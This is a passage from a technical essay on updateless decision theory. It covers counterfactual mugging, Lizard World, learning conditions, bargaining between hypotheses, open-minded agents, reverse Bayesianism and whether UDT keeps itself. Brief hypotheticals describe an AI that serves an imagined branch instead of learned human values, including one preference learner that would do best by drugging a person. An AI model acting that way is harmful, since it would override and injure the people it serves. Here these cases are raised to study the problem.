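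He adds that this matters less if there is an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. If a reward depends on conduct in many worlds, only a small part of it can then depend on conduct on Earth. However, the lizards could avoid this limitation by giving the whole reward only to agents that behave as required in *every* other world.

If no reward can be worth more than a billion dollars to the agent, the lizards can't stop it from paying Omega when their world has a prior weight below about one in 200,000. When only $5 is at stake on Earth, the weight would have to be below one in 200 million. These limits apply to the total weight of all the worlds that reward the same conduct. If rewards have no upper limit, any weight above zero could be enough to change the agent's decision.

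Dai is right that a reasonable prior would solve the problem, but we would need to know which priors are reasonable in this sense. The lizards can control the agent's behaviour even if the prior gives them a weight that looks negligible by everyday standards.

Another reader thought the strange worlds might cancel out. For every world that rewards some behaviour, there may be another that penalises it, and the agent has a problem only if one kind outweighs the other. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case. He still thinks that unless someone designs a broad prior to avoid this problem, other possibilities will often influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own branch does.

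Opposing rewards would cancel only if their weights were very close. Suppose the lizards who reward refusing Omega and another group who reward paying him each have a weight of about 1/1000, and both offer a billion dollars. The agent refuses if the first group's weight is more than about half a per cent above the second's. Under the universal prior, making a program one bit shorter doubles its weight, so we have no reason to expect such a close match.

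Someone else suggested that limits on computing power would protect the agent, because it does better to think about worlds that are more probable and easier to analyse. A world with similar limits probably won't spend its resources on ours. A world with vastly more computing power is too complicated for us to analyse, so it has little to gain by trying to influence us. This is a good reason not to search for elaborate strange worlds, but Lizard World takes only a few sentences to describe, and anyone who has read them has already done most of the analysis.

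### Two conditions on learning

Demski makes the problem more precise with two conditions. Let P_0 be the agent's prior, and let P_n be that prior updated on the agent's first n observations.

- **Learning-UDT**: for every n, there is a time t_n after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility by P_n.
- **Eventual Learning**: at each time t, the agent applies UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases without bound.

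Learning-UDT includes the case n = 0, so the agent must eventually choose the actions that are best under its original prior. Learning-UDT therefore implies UDT, apart from some early behaviour. It also requires the same actions to eventually be best under P_0, P_1, P_2 and so on. Eventual Learning doesn't imply UDT. It lets the agent delay updating its working prior, as long as it eventually updates that prior on every observation.

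According to Demski, Eventual Learning and UDT together imply Learning-UDT, but strictly this needs a further assumption. Suppose P_0 gives equal weight to three groups of worlds: those ruled out by the first observation, those ruled out by the second, and the rest. An action gains 20 in the first group, loses 10 in the second, and gains 1 in the third. The action is best according to P_0, P_2 and every later prior, but not according to P_1. If the agent first faces this choice after f(t) has reached 2, and keeps facing it forever, it can satisfy UDT and Eventual Learning by always taking the action, yet never satisfy Learning-UDT.

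In the repeated mugging, suppose the agent makes one observation a week, starting with the toss, and f(t) is t/10 rounded down. It uses P_0 for the first nine weeks and pays $900 in total. In the tenth week, the toss becomes part of its working prior and it stops paying, so it satisfies Eventual Learning. But no agent can satisfy Learning-UDT here, because paying forever is best under P_0 and refusing forever is best under P_1.

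If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the same agent always pays, because its working prior never includes the latest toss. But that prior gradually includes more of Omega's record of keeping his word. This is roughly the behaviour Demski wants, but Eventual Learning doesn't guarantee it. An agent with f(t) = t also satisfies the condition, but it updates on everything immediately, so it always refuses to pay.

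Demski acknowledges in a footnote that his definition of Learning-UDT sets no rate of learning either, and he thinks it would allow an agent that updates on everything at once. As worded, the definition allows such an agent only where the successive priors come to agree. He would like a prior that is rich enough for an agent to learn about problems like counterfactual mugging and that also makes ordinary UDT satisfy Learning-UDT, but nobody knows whether one exists.

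Demski doesn't necessarily endorse Eventual Learning as a norm. He uses it to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad. The condition would also be hard to defend as a norm without a reason to choose one f over another, since the choice of f determines how many times the agent pays.

### Puppies and rainbows

An updateless agent can learn a great deal when there is no cross-branch dependence. In one reader's example, one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation will reveal which one has the $100. The agent's best policy is to run the computation and open that envelope if it has time, and otherwise to open neither, because opening one at random would lose $4,950 on average.

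A year after the earlier essay, Demski asks in *Geometric UDT* whether an updateless machine could learn what people value. Suppose its builders know that people value either puppies or rainbows, and think the two equally likely. The machine can find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the one people don't value is worth nothing.

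In the simple version, people care only about their own world. In the other version, people who value puppies care just as much about puppies in the branch where people value rainbows, and people who value rainbows care just as much about rainbows in the puppy branch. The table gives the expected value of each policy.

| Policy | People care only about their own branch | People care equally about both branches |
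| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the simple version, the best policy is to find out what people value and make that. In the other version, the machine makes rainbows whatever it finds out. If people want puppies, it will learn this after three seconds but still make rainbows instead.

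Diffractor, a contributor to these discussions, named hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbours". They seem odd because a utility function normally scores a world by what happens in it, but a world can contain information about other worlds. For example, someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, or mathematics itself might contain a description of it. People who care about what happens in such a simulation, or in abstract mathematical structures, have nosy values. Beliefs can have the same effect, as in Lizard World. A powerful being in puppy-world might create or destroy puppies there depending on what the machine would do in rainbow-world.

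Mild nosiness doesn't stop the machine from learning. Suppose people care about the other branch k times as much as about their own. Making what people value is still worth 95, while always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + k), so the machine ignores what it has learned only if k is above 0.9. If filling the universe with puppies were worth only 50, the threshold would fall to 0.5. In this example, the less a universe full of puppies is worth, the less people have to care about the other branch before learning fails.

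One could give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski rejects this because human values may really be nosy.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought the machine was right to make rainbows, because rainbows take fewer resources to make and people who care equally about both branches, whatever their values are, gain nothing by finding out which branch they are in. Demski agreed that this would be correct if "50 per cent puppies, 50 per cent rainbows" were the best description of our preferences. But if it describes our uncertainty about our true values, he thinks we should want the machine to satisfy those values, whatever they are. He admitted that his argument is somewhat frequentist, because he seeks a guarantee about the true values instead of the best average by our own estimate.

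The commenter seems right that UDT gives no reason to object to the rainbows. If people value puppies, making what they value scores 90 and always making rainbows scores zero. If they value rainbows, making what they value scores 100 and always making rainbows scores 200. To prefer making what people value, we have to care more about avoiding the zero than about getting the extra 100.

### Limiting cross-branch dependence

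Demski's imaginary opponent rejects both ways of making an updateless agent learn. If the agent eventually updates on each fact, as Eventual Learning requires, its earlier and later preferences conflict, which gives it a reason to modify itself to stop updating. If instead we choose a prior that limits cross-branch dependence, the opponent says we have to explain why that dependence is limited in reality too, or else we are advising people to be delusional.

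Demski answered the first objection by saying that nobody had proved that an agent using UDT would keep using it. He expected an agent with a broad prior to modify itself anyway, out of ignorance. Since then, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has sketched basic results for several versions of UDT under certain assumptions. These results strengthen the opponent's case where the assumptions hold.

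A commenter on the earlier essay doubted that the assumptions hold in general. The commenter argued that a human deciding how to program an AI is probably making a choice similar to those of other humans and other evolved species, while a superintelligence making the same decision a thousand years later is probably choosing much as other superintelligences do. The human may not want the machine to act on correlations that the human's own decision doesn't share. Demski agreed that results of this kind must assume these differences away. He regards such results as checks that a theory behaves sensibly in easy cases. In the later essay *Coherent Care*, he says he isn't arguing that UDT is the perfect decision theory, though he thinks people who see no appeal in it are missing something.

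The second objection concerns a limit on cross-branch dependence. Such a limit would certainly help an agent learn. If the lizards care only about the agent's first year on Earth, the agent can wear shoes after that. If Omega stops coming after ten weeks, P_0 and P_1 no longer differ about his requests, and Learning-UDT becomes possible again. The agent keeps some of the benefits of updatelessness, but no other branch can control its actions forever.

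Demski concedes, at least provisionally, that reality doesn't forbid Lizard World or the repeated mugging. He has two suggestions for why we might assume a limit on cross-branch dependence anyway. One is an analogy with traps, which are mistakes that an agent can never undo. Nobody thinks the universe is free of deadly traps, but researchers who study learning often assume it is, because otherwise it may be irrational to explore. We could likewise assume the limit to study how updateless agents learn.

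Kosoy, who would have agents learn about logic but keep their prior about physics, similarly compares updatelessness to caution about traps. You can't safely test whether something is a trap, so to be careful you have to rely on your prior. But if you avoid everything that may be a trap according to your prior, you will miss some safe opportunities. She thinks updatelessness conflicts with learning in a similar way, because to learn you must eventually switch to something like updated probabilities, and then you can't keep acting for the sake of a branch that didn't happen.

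The comparison supports the limit as a research assumption, but it doesn't show that an agent *ought* to have a prior that respects the limit. Similarly, a theorem that assumes there are no traps gives an agent no reason to act as if there were none.

Demski also suggests that the limit might follow from an agent's limited computing power. An agent has to believe that Omega's prediction matches what it would really do, and it can believe in only finitely many such connections at once. The limit would then at least rest on a fact about agents rather than a convenient assumption about the universe. But a single belief can create a dependence that lasts forever. For example, "The lizards reward anyone who always goes barefoot" applies to every day of the agent's life. To justify the limit, someone would have to show that agents can't or shouldn't have lasting beliefs of this kind.

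### Bargaining between hypotheses

Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to Demski that an updateless policy could come from bargaining between branches. We can imagine that each hypothesis has an advocate who wants the policy to do well if that hypothesis is true. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement.

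In Demski's example, you have $500 and Omega will come five times with the same toss. He assumes that both branches would end up with $0 without an agreement, so the product of gains equals the product of final wealth.

| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
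| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is highest when the agent pays twice, at $20,500 times $300. An agent that maximised expected dollars with a prior of one half would pay all five times and average $25,250 across the two branches, compared with $10,400 if it paid twice. So bargaining makes the agent pay Omega sometimes without ruining itself after tails, which matches many people's intuitions about the repeated mugging.

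Demski notes that a fixed prior can still justify the result of a bargain, but that this prior might not give a fair coin even odds. Here it gives heads a probability of exactly 1/101. At any higher probability, the agent would want to pay five times, and at any lower one it would never pay. If Omega offered $1,000 instead of $10,000, two payments would still give the highest product, but the matching prior for heads would be 1/11. The prior therefore depends on Omega's offer, although the coin is the same. Such a number is hard to interpret as a belief about the coin or as a measure of how real the heads branch is.

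The result also depends on what happens without an agreement. If both branches would keep their $500, any payment makes the tails branch worse off, so its advocate would never agree to one. Demski recognises that the branch that gains from the mugging has nothing to offer the branch that pays, so he imagines the payments as part of a larger bargain. For example, suppose a second being makes the same offer with heads and tails swapped. If the agent pays whichever being asks, it gains $9,900 however the coin lands, so both advocates would agree.

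*Geometric UDT* turns the idea into a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and uses what an updating agent would do as the fallback. It then chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback, with no hypothesis left worse off. Demski says the resulting policy will be best under some prior, which he calls "fair", but that this prior may differ from the agent's "honest" one.

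In the nosy version of the puppy example, the fallback is to make what people value. Any change that produces more puppies produces fewer rainbows, so no change benefits both advocates, and the machine does what we'd want. Trade becomes possible if a universe full of puppies or rainbows is worth more in one branch than in the other. Suppose a universe full of puppies is worth only 50 in puppy-world, where people value puppies, but 100 in rainbow-world, where people value rainbows, and the reverse is true for rainbows. Under the fallback, each side gets 50. If the machine makes rainbows in puppy-world and puppies in rainbow-world, each side gets 100.

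When one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, anything that benefits one harms the other. Neither can gain, so the product is zero, and the rule ranks the fallback equal to a policy that helps all the other hypotheses. If the prior is so broad that *every* hypothesis about values has an exact opposite, no policy improves on the fallback without harming some hypothesis. Demski suggests that the agent might bargain only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. Someone would then have to choose the coalition, which is much like choosing a prior.

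The rule also gives mixed results in Lizard World. It protects the agent from lizards who want it to go barefoot, because Earth's advocate would be worse off agreeing to that. But Demski's original lizards reward updating, and the fallback is an agent that updates. Paying Omega would forfeit the reward in the lizards' branch, so the agent refuses to pay. Demski had hoped that a fair prior might mostly ignore Lizard World because its demands are "too greedy", but with this fallback the lizards get everything they asked for.

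Demski's better reason for adopting the rule is that one of the hypotheses is true. Under the honest prior, a machine could ignore our true values completely, even with overwhelming evidence of what they are. A machine that follows his rule serves our true values at least as well as an updating machine would. Fairness is an odd reason to adopt the rule, because we don't owe hypotheses anything.

This guarantee is attractive when we are uncertain about our values, but it conflicts with paying Omega. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, the agent must do at least as well after tails as an updating agent, which keeps its $100. The rule allows payment only if we treat "Omega tosses a fair coin" as a single hypothesis, under which a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average. *Geometric UDT* also considers weighting the hypotheses by their probability so that how we divide the prior matters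 less, but no weighting would make paying acceptable under the tails hypothesis. The rule doesn't specify which uncertainties to bargain over and which to average over, so we have to decide that before using it.

### Soto's case against a general solution

The difficulty of choosing the right stage of a logical inductor also arises for other kinds of information, and Soto thinks it has no general solution. He argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that letting your future actions depend on new information helps you respond well in some situations but lets other agents exploit you in others, and that no rule independent of your beliefs can determine when to allow this.

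In the discussion of Demski's 2024 essay, Soto questioned the idea that an agent should at least update on which beliefs it endorses. He saw no reason to think even this is safe, because some being might punish agents for doing it. When proving theorems, Demski was willing to assume that no such being exists, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly if one does.

Demski also thought an agent could get some of both benefits, for instance by paying Omega a limited number of times. Soto replied that this only divides the decisions into two groups, because for any single decision the agent either uses the information or doesn't. Demski answered that the two views are compatible, since he was mainly concerned with repeated situations.

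Both seem right. No policy can do best both in a world that rewards updating on some fact and in a world that rewards ignoring it. But some compromises may be better than others. An agent that pays Omega twice and then stops loses much less after tails than one that pays forever, and it would have received $20,000 after heads. Whether that is a good compromise depends on how much weight the heads branch deserves.

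Soto would rather look at actual human priors and our environment for signs of which kinds of updating are safe. He accepts that this approach can't be purely empirical, because we would also have to consider which worlds we care about and which we are willing to give up.

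## Letting the agent revise its prior

A theory could also give an agent a procedure for revising whatever prior it starts with, instead of a formula for the right one. The procedure specifies when to replace the prior and what to replace it with. Unlike an agent that updates, an agent that revises asks what its probabilities should have been before it saw anything.

### Open-minded updatelessness

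Sometimes an agent hasn't thought of a possibility that matters, such as a board game rule that a player discovers only halfway through. Conditioning can't fix this, because someone who is certain that either X or Y is true will stay certain however much she conditions, and will give probability zero to a third possibility that occurs to her later.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), describe two ways an updateless agent might respond to awareness growth. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. Its earlier and later preferences never conflict, but it is stuck with a plan it made before it knew of that possibility. It may also be unable to carry out the plan, for example if it discovers a rule that forbids its next move.

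An open-minded agent uses everything it is now aware of to work out the prior it should have had at the outset. It then follows the policy that is best according to this prior, among those consistent with its past actions. It defers to a better-informed version of its original prior, much as Meacham prefers ur-priors to the credences an agent happened to start with.

### Chicken with a crazy predictor

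Their main example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent is a predictor who knows her policy and moves first. She sees the predictor's move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

A normal predictor chooses the best response to Alice's policy. It swerves if she would dare whatever she saw it do, and it dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare. At first Alice has thought only of normal predictors, so she adopts the policy of always daring and expects a payoff of 0.

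Then she sees the predictor dare. It occurs to her that she may be facing a crazy predictor, one that dares regardless of her policy. Let p be the prior probability she should have given to this possibility.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Value by the revised prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

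Swerving is better if p is above 1/10. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway and crashes. An open-minded Alice who gives the two types equal weight swerves, because daring has an expected payoff of −5.

If she decides instead that p should have been 1/100, daring has an expected value of −0.1 and she dares, even though she can work out that she is about to crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so this one must be crazy. She crashes for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega. An agent that updated after the predictor dared would swerve for any value of p, because swerving then gives −1 and daring gives −10. But every normal predictor would foresee this and dare against it.

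Open-mindedness makes Alice exploitable. If a normal predictor foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it can dare so that she thinks of them. She then gets −1 from an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that keeps its old policy whenever revising it would let an adversary exploit it this way. In this game that agent always dares, which is worth −5 when p is 1/2. They prefer the exploitable agent, and this seems right as long as Alice endorses the revised prior. If she had thought of both types of predictor from the start, with the same p, she would have chosen the same policy and lost the same amount to normal predictors.

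A commenter thought Alice should have given some weight in advance to possibilities she hadn't thought of. One of the three agreed, and said it might stop her from making some bad commitments. But she still wouldn't know what to do once she thought of the crazy predictor. If she had set aside 5 per cent for unknown possibilities, she would have to decide how much of it to give to crazy predictors and whether 5 per cent was enough.

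### Revision by philosophical reflection

Macé and colleagues do not say how to choose p. Their model takes as input a theory that assigns a prior to each state of awareness. They mention the principle of indifference as an unrealistic example. A slightly more realistic approach is to consider how evolution might have shaped Alice's opponents, and how often it would produce one that likes to crash.

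This leaves room for a second kind of revision, in which an agent discovers a better principle for setting priors without thinking of any new possibility. Suppose Alice gives the two types equal weight and plans to swerve. She then reads the case against indifference, thinks about evolution instead, and concludes that p should have been 1/20. Daring is now worth −0.5, so she changes her policy, although she has learned nothing about this predictor.

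In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the three said that their original idea had included both adding possibilities to the prior and "philosophy", and that the second route would allow an objective prior if we came to think there was one. So their proposal is compatible both with Dai's hope that we will learn from philosophy what our priors should contain and with the view that nothing makes one prior correct for everyone. Macé and colleagues say it isn't clear that good principles for setting priors exist.

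Another reader worried that the proposal takes things in the wrong order, because so much depends on the unsolved question of how to set priors. The complaint is fair if we want to know what Alice should do. But even without an answer to that question, the proposal implies that a commitment should not bind an agent if the agent made it with a prior it now regards as mistaken.

### Can an agent set aside what it has learned?

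To revise its prior, an open-minded agent has to judge, after making observations, what it should have believed before making any. A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* found this suspicious because it seems to assume that an agent can remove the effects of its observations while keeping what it has worked out by reasoning. The commenter doubted that observation and reasoning are so distinct. Even if they are, reasoning raises the same problem. An agent may think of a mathematical claim and see its proof at the same moment, and it then has to decide what probability the claim deserved before the proof.

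One of the three answered that nobody knows how to assign priors to logical claims, but that every decision theory that needs such priors has this problem. That is true, though an open-minded agent faces it more often. A closed-minded agent fixes its prior once, while an open-minded agent must reconstruct one every time it thinks of something new, and each time it has more knowledge to set aside.

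The same difficulty arises with ordinary observations. Alice has just watched a car fail to swerve, and she would naturally feel that she should always have taken crazy drivers seriously. Suppose her principles, applied without hindsight, would give p = 1/20, but with hindsight she estimates 1/5. She has then partly updated without noticing. She now thinks daring is worth −2, so she swerves for −1, although daring was worth −0.5 by the first estimate.

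She also can't remove everything she has learned. Her views about evolution come from observation too, and without them she might have no basis for any value of p. So she needs to decide which parts of her knowledge she may use to reconstruct the prior. This is Demski's question of which beliefs belong in the prior and which are observations, and open-mindedness doesn't settle it.

The possibilities an agent happens to think of can also bias the result. Macé and colleagues note that Alice might have thought of a different explanation, such as that the predictor swerved and her senses deceived her. Similarly, an agent that has heard only of Omega will pay. If someone mentions No-mega and the agent gives the two beings equal weight, it will refuse. Someone who wanted it to pay could then describe a third being who rewards paying. In a reply about Chicken, one of the three authors said that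 other agents gain only by making you aware of things you would have wanted to know at the outset. But an agent that wants to know all the relevant possibilities may still be worse off if it hears only the ones someone else has selected.

### Keeping the old ratios

One way to limit such changes is to require that new possibilities not alter the relative probabilities of old ones. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed such a rule, called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible propositions that you were already aware of, then P(A)/P(B) should stay the same when you become aware of new possibilities.

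*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) illustrates reverse Bayesianism with an urn. You give red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4, and "some new colour" 1/4, then learn that the urn contains green balls. The rule requires red to remain twice as likely as blue. You could keep both probabilities and divide the last quarter between green and colours you still haven't seen, giving 1/16 to one and 3/16 to the other, but the rule allows many other divisions.

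In Chicken, the rule doesn't constrain Alice's new probabilities, because she began with a probability of 1 for normal predictors and had no second type to compare them with. She can give the crazy type 1 per cent or 99 per cent without breaking the rule, though one figure leads her to dare and the other to swerve. An agent that has just heard of No-mega must keep heads and tails equally likely, but the rule doesn't determine whether No-mega's weight should be above or below about a third, the point at which the agent stops paying Omega.

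Anna Mahtani has given counterexamples in which the rule requires too much. They work roughly like this. You are about to toss a fair coin and believe that every coin of its type has a lion on the tails side. You therefore give heads a probability of 1/2, and give tails and "the lion lands face up" 1/2 each because you take them to be the same outcome. Then it occurs to you that some of these coins have another picture on the tails side. If you keep the ratio of heads to tails, tails stays at 1/2. If you also keep the ratio of heads to the lion, the lion stays at 1/2 too, which leaves no probability for the other picture. The rule treats both ratios alike, so you have to rely on your understanding of coins to see that you should keep the first and give up the second.

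Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement. They argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones, and that when awareness grows there is no general way to tell which beliefs you should keep and which you should change. In one case, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after she told you she would be working late, and you suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that the two may be planning you a surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship than it did before, although you had already considered both.

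Going back to the prior from before the sighting doesn't remove this problem for an updateless agent, because we still have to choose which ratios to keep. Suppose that prior gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and friendship 0.9, and that a visit like this has a chance of 0.5 if there is an affair and 0.01 if there isn't. After the visit, an affair is about 85 per cent likely. If thinking of the party raises the chance of an innocent visit to 0.1, that figure falls to about 36 per cent. The prior for an affair is still 0.1, so the ratio of "an affair" to "friendship" stays the same. But the ratio of "an affair and a visit" to "friendship and a visit" changes by a factor of ten, because the probability of the first stays at 0.05 while the second rises from 0.009 to 0.09.

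Several standard arguments, some about accuracy and some about betting, all support conditioning on new evidence. Pettigrew asked whether they could also settle how to respond to awareness growth. He found that they support different rules, some of which seem too weak and others too strong, and concluded that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less tightly than our response to new evidence. This matters more for an updateless agent than for a learner, because a learner can make up for a poor revision by conditioning on later evidence.

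### An agent that doubts its prior

Schipper considers someone who isn't fully confident in her prior from the start. She assigns probabilities to several candidate priors and uses the most probable one.

Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in a prior that makes p and not-p equally likely, and 10 per cent confident in one that makes p twice as likely as not-p. (Here p is simply a proposition.) She uses the first. Then she becomes aware of a second proposition, q, and each candidate has to be extended to cover it. There are ten extensions of the first that she takes seriously, and she gives each of them 9 per cent. She takes only one extension of the second seriously, so it keeps the full 10 per cent. It is now the most probable single candidate, and she switches to it. The ratio of p to not-p goes from 1:1 to 2:1, although she followed reverse Bayesianism for every candidate and for her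 confidence in them. (The figures that Schipper prints for the extension of the second prior contain a slip, but it doesn't affect the argument.)

With a finer division of the first prior, the switch can happen even if her initial doubt is tiny. Schipper suggests reading the result either as a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or as a generalisation of it that might suit discoveries important enough to undermine a person's reasons for her old prior. However, the switch happens because she chooses the single most probable candidate, and that choice is sensitive to how finely she divides the candidates. If she averaged them, her probability for p would be about 0.517 both before and after.

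Averaging candidate priors and choosing one of them can also lead to different decisions about Omega. Suppose an agent is 40 per cent confident in a prior that gives heads a probability of 0.5 and 60 per cent confident in one that gives it 0.005. The average is 0.203, so an agent that averages pays. An agent that chooses the more probable candidate refuses. With these candidates, an agent that averages pays whenever the first has a weight above 1/101, while an agent that chooses pays only when that weight is above one half. An agent that is unsure of its prior therefore needs a rule for handling its doubt as well as a degree of doubt. An agent that averages once and never updates is a standard updateless agent with the averaged prior.

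### Using our own prior

Demski prefers to treat doubt differently. His imaginary opponent had said that a machine running UDT for humans should have exactly the human prior. Demski grants that we know precisely what humans value, but points out that nobody knows precisely what the human prior is. The opponent suggests that the machine could estimate it by studying people. Demski asks whether the machine should be updateless about what it finds.

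The opponent imagines that we have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and can't tell which is ours, though the machine will be able to. Suppose P₁ is the human prior, and P₂ is so bad that a machine giving them equal weight would cause a catastrophe according to P₁. The opponent concludes that the machine should update on which of the two is correct. Demski replies that this is the theory he himself proposes.

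As with the puppies and rainbows, the danger arises only with cross-branch dependence. Suppose that under P₁, the machine can do 100 units of good by building hospitals. Under P₂, lizards will provide 1,000 units of good, but only if the machine would build monuments to them even after discovering that P₁ is the human prior. If the machine weights P₁ and P₂ equally, a policy of building hospitals after that discovery is worth 50 and a policy of building monuments is worth 500, so it builds the monuments even after it finds out that we have P₁.

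Demski then argues that people shouldn't simply run UDT on their best guess at a prior either, since we are unsure which prior we endorse. He wants some updating, as with Eventual Learning, but here the updating is about the prior itself. The thought experiment supports this because the machine's designers want it to serve the human prior, whichever that is, and would not accept a good average across the candidates. Treating the human prior as a target this way makes sense if there is a fact about which prior is ours. Demski's opponent assumes there is, but nobody in the dialogue says what that fact consists in.

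In a related discussion, one participant argued for giving a machine our beliefs as well as our values. Suppose a machine has exactly your values but believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, and you don't trust it about this. It could still make plans that you have good reason to reject. If you do trust the machine's methods, you should already rely on its conclusions under your own prior, so the machine loses nothing by using that prior. People believe many false things, such as that ghosts exist, so the participant wanted the machine to use the prior that people would endorse on reflection rather than the one their behaviour reveals.

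*Policy Alignment* also doubts that a machine should separate people's beliefs from their preferences only to discard the beliefs. It suggests that we may not need to learn the human utility function by itself, partly because the same choices fit many pairs of priors and utilities. A machine could instead learn how people rank policies. This would avoid the mistake of the adviser who corrected agent B's prior but left its values alone. But it depends on people having such a ranking, and most people have never compared policies for worlds that contain both Omega and No-mega.

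### Where the learning starts

A machine that learns someone's prior from evidence needs a prior of its own to interpret that evidence. Kosoy accepts this, and her machine bases its starting prior on a measure of complexity. The error bound for universal priors limits how much error a poor starting language can add to the machine's predictions of what its user will say about coins, urns and the weather.

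The starting prior matters more for questions unlike any that the user has answered. A participant in a discussion of a similar scheme imagined training two neural networks with different architectures on the same human judgments. The networks would almost certainly disagree about some new cases, and since they had learned from the same judgments, the disagreement would have to come from their architectures. A machine that extends its user's views to Lizard World would likewise rely partly on its own assumptions.

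The same thing happens when machines learn preferences. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* says that a machine needs a "bridging law" to connect what people do with what they want. If the law is that people pursue their true goals apart from some random noise, it is false, and learning ends badly for almost any prior the machine starts with. In some versions, the machine does best by its own standard if it drugs the person. A law stating only that people are biased and know their goals imperfectly is true, but it doesn't specify the biases. A machine learning someone's prior would need a similar law. For instance, when a person gives No-mega a low probability, the machine would have to decide whether this is a considered judgment or a failure of imagination.

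The user could try to end the regress by reflecting on No-mega until her opinion settles, then having the machine adopt the result. Reflection might lead her to reject a prior that she had only because of how she listed the possibilities, as Alice did when she gave up indifference. It also doesn't require a starting point free of assumptions, which Dai argued is impossible to find.

But the prior she settles on isn't necessarily correct. She would be judging candidate priors with the prior she already has, so her approval of it is only weak evidence in its favor. She might also settle on different priors depending on which arguments she heard first. Reflection can end the regress by reaching a prior she no longer wants to change, which is enough if the aim is to find a prior that is right for her. If the aim is a prior that is correct for everyone, someone would have to show that different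 people would reach the same prior by reflecting.

### Would UDT choose to keep itself?

If reflection is supposed to end with a stable prior and decision rule, it matters whether an agent using UDT would want to keep using it. Researchers call a theory "tiling" if agents that follow it would build successors that also follow it. Demski and others have sketched proofs that UDT tiles, but these proofs depend on assumptions.

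In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden gives a case in which an agent following a related theory, evidential decision theory (EDT), does not choose UDT for its successor. EDT recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Alice follows EDT, and she and Bob each build a program to act for them. Each program can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Neither side can see or predict what the other does.

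Alice can build a program that always refuses or one that runs an updateless version of EDT with her prior. That prior gives a 50 per cent chance that Bob builds an updateless program too, and two such programs would almost certainly act alike. Her updateless program would therefore calculate that paying is worth about −$1 + ½ × $10 = $4 and refusing about $0, so it would pay.

But Alice also believes that *her* choice of program tells her nothing about which program Bob builds or what it does. If Bob's side pays with probability r, building the updateless program is worth 10r − 1 to her and building the one that refuses to pay is worth 10r, so she builds the one that refuses. Finnveden adds that building the updateless program would be much better if the two sides could inspect each other's programs.

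In a reply to Demski's essay, he suggested that the argument also applies when the parent is itself updateless. The parent would not build a copy of itself, because the successor's decision may be correlated with facts, such as what Bob's program does, that are not correlated with the parent's choice of successor.

Demski answered that the useful question is under what assumptions a theory tiles. Ruling out Finnveden's example would require assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that guarantees it. Demski expected to need an assumption of this sort. It fits Yudkowsky's view that such results must assume the world responds only to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrives at it. Finnveden agreed that the assumption would probably defeat his example, but called it a big one that he wouldn't generally want to make for practical purposes. Demski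 added that if UDT fails to tile without it but still chooses its successor reasonably, he would count that as a success.

Open-minded agents raise the same issue. Macé and colleagues think that such an agent would want to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness takes more computation, if the agent expects to end up with beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others would treat it differently. For instance, a closed-minded policy might be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

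In Finnveden's example, Alice accepts her prior, including both that the two updateless programs would act alike and that her own choice is independent of Bob's. She rejects a successor that acts on the first belief when only the second matters to her. So the example counts against the decision rule more directly than against the prior. But the correlations that Demski's assumption equates are part of the prior, so the assumption also restricts priors. It restricts how an agent's choices correlate with other events but doesn't determine how much weight each branch should have. An agent that gives heads 50 per cent and one that gives it 0.5 per cent could both satisfy the assumption, and both could build successors that kept their priors.

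## Priors for agents who deal with one another

The two updateless agents who disagree about Omega's coin might ask where their priors came from. If they learned that someone had picked both at random, it would seem odd for either to keep trusting its own. The economist Robin Hanson turned this thought into a condition on priors. Others have hoped that the right prior is the one that does best when agents meet.

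### Pre-rationality

Economists usually model a group of agents with a set of possible states of the world, a prior for each agent, and a description of what each agent can observe. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, points out that everyone in such a model knows everyone's prior for certain, so nobody can reason about where the priors came from. He therefore gives each agent a wider set of beliefs, a "pre-prior", which covers both the state of the world and which agents receive which priors. Write q_i for agent i's pre-prior and p_1, …, p_N for the priors that nature gives the N agents. Agent i is pre-rational if, for every event E,

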